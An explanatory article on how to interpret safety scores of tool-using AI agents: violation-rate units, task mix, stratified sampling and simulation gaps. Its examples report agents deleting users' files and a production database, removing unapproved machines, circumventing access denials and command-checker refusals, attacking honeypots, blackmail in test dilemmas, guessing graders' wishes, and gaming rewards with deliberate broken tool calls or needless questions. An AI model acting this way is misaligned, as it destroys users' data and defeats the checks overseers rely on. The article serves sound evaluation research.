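# Reading safety scores from simulated and real sessions of reinforcement-learning agents

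## What a safety score for a trained agent measures

A safety score for an AI agent summarises how often, or how readily, the agent broke a given rule over a set of sessions. Most agents with such scores today are large language models that use tools to read files, run commands, send messages and browse the web. They learned much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Developers publish the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

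One agent can have very different safety scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, scored 0.83 out of 1 on a test of whether it leaves a user's changes intact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Sol's successor, reports that Sol's rate of destructive actions in simulated office work was 2.9%, and 0.0% when it also had written instructions on when to ask for permission. In July, users reported that Sol had deleted their personal files and, in one case, a production database. These results can all be true because the tasks, surroundings and counting methods differed.

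### A coding agent that must not delete the wrong files

An agent that writes software carries out a user's request by issuing a series of commands to the computer. Suppose it must not delete files outside its task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this rule is easy to break because even a mild request like "clean the folder" can lead to commands that erase a whole directory tree or discard work the user has not yet saved to the project's history.

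*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, here the file system, the command line, the project's tests and the user. At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t (which files exist and what they contain), and the agent sees only part of it. The agent takes an action a_t, such as running a command. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) and returns an observation, such as the command's output. During training, it also returns a reward r_t.

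The agent's policy, π(a_t | h_t), is the probability it gives to each possible action given the history h_t, which is everything it has seen and done so far. A language model's parameters determine its policy. An episode is one run from the request to the end of the work, usually called a "session" outside training. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^k · r_{t+k}], where the discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

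Deleted files affect this sum only if the reward accounts for them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes an earlier coding agent that learned on real-world programming tasks to run tests repeatedly until they passed. An agent rewarded only for passing tests would receive the full reward for working code even if it had also deleted an unrelated directory. When developing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's engineers noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. They therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits to the training environment, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This training addresses one way an agent can lose files, but it may or may not carry over to others, such as mistyping a path.

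To produce a safety score, an evaluator takes the policy as training left it, runs it through some sessions, and counts violations.

### Four places to watch the agent

The first place is the training environment, which consists of the tasks, tools and reward the agent learned with. A developer has vast numbers of episodes there and full knowledge of the state, so it can check exactly which files disappeared. But training has pushed the policy towards good behaviour in these same situations, so a low violation rate there mainly shows that the training worked.

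In a simulated session the task, the tools or the user are artificial, and the situation need not have occurred in training. According to Li and colleagues, such environments are useful because real interaction is expensive, risky and hard to reproduce, and it exposes private data. In a simulation, an evaluator can put a valuable file where the agent might damage it and see what happens, without harming anyone. The GPT-5.6 overwrite test works this way, with user changes planted in the workspace. The weakness of simulation is that somebody has to think of the situation beforehand.

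A replayed session starts from a recording. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an older model, keep everything up to a certain user message, and let the new model write the next response. The requests therefore come from real users. The evaluator sees the new model's response but not how the user would have reacted to it, and when that response involves tools, the evaluator needs a substitute for the live systems. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in this way and found about 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol. Serious flags are those rated 3 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 4. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting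 cloud data without approval.

Real sessions involve actual users, permissions and losses. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the most common cause of the July deletions. The agent tried to create a temporary folder by redefining $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. He said this happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that confines it to the project folder. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, goes further and says that every reported deletion happened in that unprotected mode. A score based only on task success could miss the behavior that the developer Joey Kudish described. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, he said that the agent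 had finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never asked for.

Reports like these prove that violations can happen in real use, but they don't give a rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many sessions had none. Systematic monitoring comes closer to giving one. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions by March 2026, with about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the agents, so even a log of real use can contain simulated sessions.

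### Per action, per task, per session

The size of a violation rate depends on its denominator. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT use conversation turns, and predict that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with Sol would break the harassment policy. The denominator can also change within one table. In the Astra card's office simulations without the permission instructions, OpenAI gives Sol an overall rate of misaligned outcomes of 18.8% and a rate of unauthorised transactions of 38.0%. Unauthorised transactions are one kind of misaligned outcome, so the second rate must have a smaller denominator, presumably the tasks in which the agent had a chance to spend money.

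Converting between units takes one line of arithmetic and one large assumption. Suppose that 0.1% of a coding agent's actions are violations and that a session has 200 actions, which is not extreme: Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each action is independent of the others, a session contains no violation with probability 0.999^200, or about 0.82. It contains at least one with probability

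1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18.

An agent can act safely in 99.9% of its actions and still commit a violation in nearly one session in five. If each action has probability p of being a violation, independently of the others, then a session of n actions contains at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The share of sessions with a violation depends heavily on whether violations occur independently of one another. If 1,000 sessions of 200 actions each contain 200 violations in total, the rate per action is 0.1% however the violations are distributed. The share of sessions affected is 20% if no session has more than one violation, 2% if violations come in runs of ten, each in a different session, and 0.1% if all 200 occur in a single session.

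Violations are likely to come in runs. In one internal session that OpenAI describes, a user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. This is one violation if we count by session but several if we count by action, all resulting from the same mistake. Outside conditions can also produce runs. Williams and colleagues remark that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, and a ten-minute outage affects every action the agent takes during that time.

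The assumption is also a problem when someone estimates the success rate for a single attempt from the rate over many. OpenAI reports tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, 27.0% would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt. But the score would also be 27.0% if every attempt succeeded in 27% of the scenarios and none succeeded in the rest, and the single-attempt rate would then be 27%.

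### The parts of a rate

Once the unit is fixed, the violation rate over a set of sessions is a weighted average:

V = Σ w_k · v_k

Here k indexes the types of task, w_k is the share of sessions of type k, and v_k is the violation rate on that type in a given environment. The shares w_k make up the task mix.

Suppose that 90% of a coding agent's sessions involve writing new code, with violations in 0.01% of them; 9% involve files that the user is editing at the same time, with violations in 0.5%; and 1% are cleanup jobs, with violations in 5%. The overall violation rate is then V = 0.009% + 0.045% + 0.050%, or about 0.1% of sessions. Cleanup jobs account for almost half of the sessions with violations, even though they make up only 1% of all sessions.

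v_k is a property of the agent and its environment together. The GPT-5.3-Codex card explains that OpenAI's sandbox restricts file edits to the current workspace by default. A command that would change files in the home directory fails in the sandbox and succeeds in full-access mode, even though the policy and the request are identical. An evaluator can record the access mode as part of the task type or as part of the environment, as long as the choice is the same on both sides of a comparison. The evaluator also has to decide whether a deletion that the sandbox blocked counts as a violation.

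The formula also takes apart the difference between a simulated score and a real one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap for a policy as a metric's value in simulation minus the same metric's value in reality. For a violation rate this becomes

V(sim) − V(real) = Σ [w_k(sim) − w_k(real)] · v_k(sim) + Σ w_k(real) · [v_k(sim) − v_k(real)].

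The first sum is the error from having the wrong mix of tasks. The second is the error from the agent behaving differently on the same tasks in the simulation. Williams and colleagues measured both parts for replayed ChatGPT conversations, using ratios instead of the differences in the formula. They found that the two errors can push the total in opposite directions and partly cancel. A simulated total close to the real one is therefore weak evidence that either part is small.

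Not every error enters through w_k or v_k, as the table shows.

| Source of error | What it changes | With the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks sampled | w_k | The test has too few cleanup jobs |
| Environment's responses (fidelity) | v_k | The simulated server never times out |
| Agent recognises a test (evaluation awareness) | v_k | The agent takes more care because the folder looks staged |
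| Grader, the person or program that decides what counts as a violation | The recorded v_k; behaviour stays the same | The grader overlooks a deletion inside a long script |
| Number of sessions | How far the estimate of V may lie from V | 500 sessions happen to contain no violation |
| Baseline, the agent or earlier score used for comparison | Nothing in V; only the verdict on it | The older model ran without a sandbox |

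### How often, and whether at all

People use safety scores to answer two different questions. The first is how often the agent will delete the wrong files once it is in use, which V measures if every w_k is taken from real use. The second is whether any situation will make the agent delete the wrong files. That depends on the largest v_k that an evaluator can find, regardless of the shares w_k, so a situation that arises once in a million sessions counts as much as a daily one.

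Stress tests address the second question. An evaluator picks situations because they are hard, and the resulting percentage is a v_k for those situations. One test in the Astra card begins when the agent has run into a barrier such as an access-denied error. OpenAI found that Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at maximum reasoning effort. This is useful to know about the two models, even if most of the situations were low-stakes. The 64% can't be used as Sol's rate in ordinary sessions, because most of those may contain no such barrier. Estimating that rate also requires the share of sessions that contain the tested situations, which the stress test does not measure. If Sol's 2.9% rate of destructive actions held in a set of situations, they would add 0.29 percentage points to V if they made up one session in ten, but only about 0.003 if they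 made up one in a thousand.

A model with a better stress-test score may not misbehave less in use. Williams and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT traffic. They compared how well replays and a set of prompts that earlier models had failed on predicted whether a type of violation would become more or less common after release. Among violations whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while the replays did so 92% of the time. The study covered categories of disallowed chat content, so the result may not carry over to file deletion, but it is evidence against treating a stress score as a forecast.

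Replays can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its method can measure at about one violation in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has roughly a 10% chance of containing it, but about ten instances would be expected in a service that handles a hundred million. To find such a failure before release, someone has to guess what situation produces it and build that situation.

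## How the mix of tasks changes the score

A test suite is a fixed collection of test tasks, and the person who assembles it decides how many tasks of each type go in. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are routine and half are high-risk, and an agent commits violations in 0.02% of routine sessions and 2% of high-risk ones. The suite score is

0.5 × 0.02% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.01%.

In real use, 99.5% of sessions are routine. If the agent's rate on each type stays the same, its real violation rate is

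0.995 × 0.02% + 0.005 × 2% ≈ 0.03%.

The suite score is about 34 times too high as a forecast, although every measurement in it is correct. The second calculation uses reweighting, which replaces the suite's task shares with those found in real use.

Reweighting only works for task types in the suite. Suppose 5% of real sessions are of a type missing from the suite, and the agent's rate on them is 1%. They add 0.05 percentage points to the real rate, while the other 95% of sessions add only about 0.028 points. The real rate is then about 0.078%, more than twice the reweighted estimate. The original 1.01% is still too high, and would be too low only if the agent's rate on the missing type were above about 20%. A suite of only routine tasks would score 0.02% and understate the real rate by a factor of about four.

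An evaluator who knows nothing about the missing type can still give bounds. If a share u of real sessions is of untested types with an unknown rate r, and V_c is the reweighted rate on the rest, then

V = (1 − u) · V_c + u · r.

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, a u of 5% puts the real rate anywhere between 0.028% and 5.03%. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on u. Estimating u is fairly easy because it only requires sorting real sessions by type, without deciding which ones contain violations.

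The mix can also change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose a second agent has a violation rate of 0.05% on routine tasks and 0.5% on high-risk ones. It scores 0.275% on the half-and-half suite, far better than the first agent's 1.01%. In real use, leaving the missing type aside, its rate is 0.052%, compared with 0.030% for the first agent. Someone who chose the second agent for its suite score would get more violations overall, though fewer in high-risk sessions, where each one may do more damage.

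Benchmarks often give every type of task the same weight. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. Across 12 agents, language models acting as judges rated 47.1% of episodes unsafe on average, and more than 60% for some kinds of risk, such as being misled by false context. Equal numbers are sensible for comparing kinds of risk, but they make the 47.1% average depend on how the risks are divided. Splitting one of the worst kinds into three would change the average.

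### Threats at the start of a session

Sessions can also differ in how many tasks come before the dangerous request, which evaluators don't usually record. Most agent safety benchmarks present the request as the first task of a fresh session, while a deployed agent may receive it after a series of ordinary tasks. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested whether this matters. Their benchmark, SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents), contains 400 threats, in which a user asks the agent to do something harmful with tools such as a bank account, an email system or a file system. Before the threat, the agent completes 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks, and this number is the depth. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then judges whether the agent carried out or intended the harmful action.

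All seven models that Sun and colleagues tested were safer at depth 20 than at depth 0, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.7% safe to 57.8%, and 33 points of that gain came after a single ordinary task. Gemma4-26B, the safest model at the start, went from 82.9% to 91.8%. Both models' unsafe rates fell by slightly more than half, despite the large difference in their percentage-point gains, and those of three other models fell by about half. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, but Gemma4-26B dipped from 87.7% at depth 1 to 85.8% at depth 3.

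To find the cause, the researchers altered the conversation before the threat. Safety still rose when they kept the ordinary requests but replaced the agent's replies with unrelated text, so the requests seem to matter more than the replies. An agent can also look safer because it has stopped using its tools, and something like this probably happened when they replaced the replies with short, agreeable sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's safety score then reached 90.5%, but its score on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 78% to 50%. With its own replies left in place, its API-Bank score rose from 79% to 87%, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the main result for that model.

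A test that puts every threat at the start therefore measures only one type of session. At depth 0, Llama-3.3-70B acted unsafely in 76.4% of cases, compared with 40.3% at depth 10. If one in five harmful requests opened a session and the others came after ten ordinary tasks, the rate would be

0.2 × 76.4% + 0.8 × 40.3% ≈ 47.5%.

The usual kind of test would overstate this rate by 29 points. For deliberate misuse, however, the score at depth 0 may be more relevant, because an attacker can always open a new session.

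SODA's results don't justify a general correction. All seven models have open weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the most capable commercial agents may behave differently. The tools were simulated, and a single model did the judging. On Agent Safety Bench, a separate benchmark whose harmful requests are less explicit, the average gain was only 8 points. The content of the earlier conversation also matters. Sun and colleagues cite attacks that escalate over several turns, where a longer history makes a model less safe.

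A bigger limitation for the coding agent that must not delete the wrong files is that SODA's threats are harmful requests the agent should refuse, whereas the July deletions were mistakes made during legitimate work. After completing twenty ordinary tasks, an agent may be better at recognising a fraudulent transfer but no better at getting a file path right.

### What a low rate in training can mean

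Scores from the training environment have the same problem with the mix, since a developer chooses training tasks for what the agent can learn from them rather than for how common they are. Reweighting can't fix a second problem, which is that training has already selected the policy for scoring well in that environment, and quite different policies can pass that selection.

Suppose a developer penalises a coding agent for reverting the user's edits. The agent might learn to protect any work it has not been asked to change, or it might learn only to leave alone files that change while it is working. Both policies would earn the same reward and have the same violation rate in training, but only the first would protect the files in a cleanup job involving a folder that nobody has touched for months.

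Researchers at Anthropic produced a toy version of this problem by training models on different descriptions of the values they should hold, then fine-tuning them all on the same data about cheese preferences. Each model then applied the values from its own description to new items and to political opinions in areas such as transport and art. Nobody could have distinguished the models using only the cheese data.

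Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious case in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas, where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar generated dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%.

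Training on dilemmas close to the test improved results on that test, but not on a broader audit that the training data did not resemble. A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size matched the improvement on the test and gave the best overall result on the audit. In this smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no tools and no temptation to misbehave. Most of these experiments taught the model to imitate example transcripts, but Kutasov and colleagues say they saw similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on dilemmas close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

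Training sessions are still worth reading because they can reveal behaviour that the reward did not measure. For its 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. An older model summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. In about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8's reasoning included guesses about what would please a grader, even where this differed from what the task was asking for. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. The researchers also found it recovering reference solutions from a project's version history. They saw no clear deception unrelated to solving the task and no sign of unexpected coherent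 goals.

The 0.1% counts reasoning, whether or not it led to a bad action, and combines episodes from early and late in training, though the policy changed in between. It is therefore not a violation rate for the finished model. The count may also be too low, because Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that some similar reasoning never appeared in the text. Anthropic found no matching increase in bad behaviour in its other tests, but agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of whether the model games its training.

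Training can also cause violations in tasks very different from the ones it was meant for. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It removed the training for the next model, Opus 4.8. In Andon Labs' simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the earlier misconduct, but it earned less and fell for scams more easily. A high score for business skill during training would not have revealed the dishonesty.

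### Held-out tests and their overlap with training

A held-out test uses tasks that were not used in training, so a policy can't do well merely by repeating what earned reward during training. How much a good result proves depends on how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

OpenAI added an explanation of this to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it. It had written two of the tests after training was complete. One was the test with access-denied errors, and the other begins just after a model that checks risky commands has refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give forbidden help, and generated half of the fixed prompts with an attacker model that had produced no training data. The simulated office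 work was closer to training, because OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow the permission instructions.

OpenAI built another test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked that company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and added a honeypot, an easier target outside the assigned task that also held an answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but had not built training environments with honeypots to prepare for this test, so the result is evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar case. OpenAI calls it limited evidence about other tasks because the test covers only two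 planted services.

Because the test was written after training, Astra can't have practised on those exact tasks, but it may have practised on similar ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the changes intended to improve Astra's alignment ranged from what went into its pre-training data to how it was graded during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell from this how close a test was to something the model had learned.

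People who design both the training and the test tend to think of the same failures, which is a good reason to have somebody else write some of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote its own test of whether Astra stays within bounds during difficult cybersecurity tasks. In the test's scenario, earlier attempts at the task have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. Other language models simulated all of the tools. Astra often suspected this, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour. This test and the honeypot test differ in more than who wrote them, but a reader who had seen only the honeypot result would probably not have expected 12%.

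Shared templates are another source of overlap. For each kind of risk in their benchmark, Jia and colleagues had experts write seven scenarios. They then had a language model generate 100 more from these examples and a common specification, and kept 60. The specification covers how the agent might fail, which actions are safe or risky, and how the simulated user applies pressure. If a developer trained an agent on 40 of these scenarios and tested it on the other 27, the test scenarios would be nominally held out, but the agent would already have faced the same kind of risk with different details.

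When training and testing use the same grader, new tasks won't reveal the violations that the grader misses. Suppose it misses deletions inside long scripts. Training will then reward an agent for deleting files that way if it helps finish the task, and the grader will miss those deletions on the held-out tasks too. Anthropic raises a related concern about a test in which one Claude model scores how well another follows its written principles. It warns that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to following the principles. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to expand the scenarios, play the attacker and act as the main judge, but they checked its verdicts against three other models and human reviewers.

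### Testing rare situations without distorting the rate

Testing the agent on a random sample of real tasks would give the right mix automatically, but the sample would contain few of the high-risk sessions that evaluators most want to know about. In the example at the start of the section, 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would include about 50 high-risk ones, and the agent would commit a violation in about one of those. Fifty sessions are too few to tell a 2% violation rate from a 5% rate with any confidence.

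Stress tests cover situations that a random sample of a few thousand sessions might not contain. Anthropic's automated audit starts from about 1,300 mostly handwritten descriptions of unusual situations. Some ask a model to explore continuations of real sessions in which an agent had acted destructively, and 23 begin with real sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. The average score on a stress test doesn't estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use, and OpenAI gives the same warning about its Challenging Prompts.

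Stratified sampling makes it possible to study the rare cases and still estimate the real rate. The evaluator divides real use into types, called strata, and draws a chosen number of sessions at random from each, taking many more from the rare and dangerous types than their share would give them. The evaluator then puts the violation rate measured within each type into the weighted average V = Σ w_k · v_k, with the real shares as the weights. If violations in different sessions are independent and n_k is the number of sessions tested from type k, the standard error of the resulting estimate V̂, roughly the typical size of its chance error, is

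SE(V̂) = √( Σ w_k² · v_k(1 − v_k) / n_k ).

The table applies this to the two types in the example, with 10,000 test sessions in total and the real shares known.

| High-risk sessions tested | Standard error of the overall rate (true value 0.030%) | Standard error of the high-risk rate (true value 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, as in real use | 0.017 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 0.015 points | 0.63 points |
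| 5,000 | 0.020 points | 0.20 points |

Testing 500 high-risk sessions estimates both the overall rate and the high-risk rate more precisely than a representative sample does. Testing 5,000 makes the estimate of the high-risk rate ten times as precise as in a representative sample, but makes the estimate of the overall rate slightly less precise. The overall rate is most precise when n_k is proportional to w_k · √(v_k(1 − v_k)), which here means giving about 5% of the test sessions to high-risk tasks.

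The best split between routine and high-risk test sessions also depends on how much harm each violation does. If a high-risk violation does 100 times as much harm as a routine one, high-risk sessions account for about 98% of the expected harm, even though they make up 0.5% of use. An evaluator who wants the most precise estimate of total harm should then make about 83% of the test sessions high-risk.

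The method depends on good estimates of the real shares. If the evaluator believes that 1% of sessions are high-risk when the true figure is 0.5%, the estimated rate rises from 0.030% to 0.040%, and more testing will not correct the error. The shares have to come from records of real use, sorted by the same definitions as the test tasks. It also helps to have a stratum for sessions that fit none of the definitions and to draw some test tasks from it, because a missing type would turn up there.

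Task types also have to be narrow. When the UK AI Security Institute changed its instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's malicious actions fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. An evaluator who treated "difficult cybersecurity tasks" as one type would get a rate between 0.4% and 12%, depending on how many of the sampled tasks had the clearer instructions.

Finally, the sessions within each stratum have to be a random sample of sessions of that type. Many suites break this condition by design. OpenAI made its simulated office tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and chose the hardest ExploitGym problems for the honeypot test. Multiplying the violation rate on such tasks by the share of office work or hacking exercises in real use would treat every session of that type as one of the hardest.

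## How simulated tools, users and timing change what the agent does

A test with the right mix of tasks can still give the wrong violation rate, because an agent may behave differently on the same task in a simulation than in reality. Liu and colleagues sort the causes into four gaps: what the agent observes, the actions it can take, how the environment changes after an action (the transition), and the reward. These are elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment. Liu and colleagues write about task performance and don't discuss violation rates. Each gap can make a violation rate too high or too low, but simplified environments will probably make it too low more often.

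### The four gaps

The observation gap is the difference between what the agent sees in a simulation and what it would see in reality. A simulated project folder may hold a dozen files with sensible names. A real one may hold thousands, including the only copy of an important document in a folder called "old2". The agent can tell more easily which files matter in the simulated folder, so its violation rate there underestimates the real one. Real requests also tend to give less guidance. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind the agent in Cursor's code editor, reports that tasks from the company's own engineers had a median description of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

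Messier observations can also lower the real rate, if they make the agent fail harmlessly. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which replacing English requests with Chinese ones raised GPT-5's error rate in calling tools from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the tool needed English ones. If the same mistake put a nonexistent folder name in a delete command, the command would delete nothing.

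The action gap is a difference between simulated and real sessions in the tools the agent can use or in how its actions take effect. If the simulated delete tool moves files to a recycle bin and the real command removes them for good, the simulation can't produce a permanent loss, so its rate of harm is too low. The rate is too high if the simulation gives the agent permissions that the product's sandbox would withhold. An evaluator can isolate the effect of tools by changing only the tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for money transfers by giving a model the same prompts and rules with and without working tools.

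The transition gap is a difference between what happens after an action in simulation and what happens after the same action in a real session. Suppose an agent backs up a folder and then deletes the original without checking that the backup worked. In a simulation where every command succeeds, no data is lost. On a real server, the backup may time out, and the same two commands then destroy the user's files. The rate of data loss measured in simulation is therefore too low.

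When a language model simulates the tools, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour can be too high, because the model may report damage that real software would have prevented. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2% for tests with such tools, from earlier work by Ruan and colleagues. It also finds that rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones covering similar risks. This may be because simplified tests miss violations, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks. An agent may also recognise from unrealistic responses that it is being tested, and this alone can change its behaviour.

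The reward gap is the difference between what the simulation rewards and what people actually want. It affects behaviour mainly through training, since an agent that wasn't penalised for deleting files may have learned to be careless with them. If the evaluator scores the test by the same incomplete standard, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour will be too low. The rate will be too high if the standard penalises things users don't mind, such as the agent removing temporary files it created.

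Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured how much different kinds of disturbance reduce accuracy. They tested 21 models on 199 short tool-use tasks altered in 22 ways, each based on a problem from public software projects or published research. Altered observations, such as typos, lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Confusing extra tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, failed tool calls by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's price or speed by about 40. When given misleading information, models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher price. Larger models were not reliably better at handling failed calls or misleading information.

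These figures don't predict how often agents will fail in real use. In the tests of failed calls, the first call failed every time. If the first call failed in one real session in 50, a 30-point drop in accuracy in those sessions would lower overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. All the tasks were single requests and, apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models had at most 32 billion parameters.

Accuracy and safety may also move in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues compared a small model trained on altered tasks with one trained on the original versions. The model trained on altered tasks gave up less often after a failed tool call, and it had 702 total failures, compared with 808 for the other model. But its failures included more wrong tool calls, about 462 compared with 428. On the benchmark, a wrong call is no worse than giving up, but it could be much worse if the agent has access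 to a delete command.

### Why people are harder to simulate than computers

An evaluator can install the same operating system and programs in a simulation as on a real machine, and most commands will then have the same result. The evaluator can't copy the user this way, because what a person types next depends on what they know, what they notice and how patient they are, and much of this never appears in the conversation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that coding is much easier to simulate faithfully than robotics, and that the greatest remaining difficulty is simulating the person directing the agent.

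Evaluators often use a language model in place of a human user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, all with the same agent. The simulated users varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. When asked to judge the agent, they often rated it higher than people did.

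A simulated user who explains everything at the start leaves the agent less to guess, which probably makes the simulated violation rate too low. The lack of objections could make it too high or too low. A real user who sees the agent open the wrong folder may stop it before it deletes anything, while an impatient one may tell it to skip the checks.

No single correction seems able to remove these errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. This study also measured task success, but a test with simulated users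 could easily estimate violations more accurately for some groups of users than for others.

A simulated user may also be too careful for a safety test. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) finds that simulated users often over-apply security advice or behave in an idealised way. Real people tend to disclose more when they have explicit control over their information, but some simulations reversed this effect. This matters for failures like the July file deletions, most of which happened with the sandbox switched off. A simulated user who followed security advice would have left the sandbox on, so the test would not have covered the dangerous setting.

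### Training on real users

One way to remove the errors of a simulated user is to do without one, as Cursor did when training its coding model, Composer. The model had learned in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues wanted to remove the remaining mismatch with real use, especially errors from modelling the user.

In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. They turn the users' responses into rewards, update the model, and test whether anything has become worse. If the results are good, they release the new version. The whole process takes about five hours, so the version they train is identical or almost identical to the one that produced the data. In a comparison on live traffic, the method increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages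 by 3.13%, but neither measure counts safety violations.

Composer soon found ways to game the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, and so avoided a negative reward. To see why this pays, suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for trying is

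p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A discarded example has no effect on training, much like a reward of 0, so a broken call is the better choice on any task the model will probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Questions are often appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking more and more of them. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

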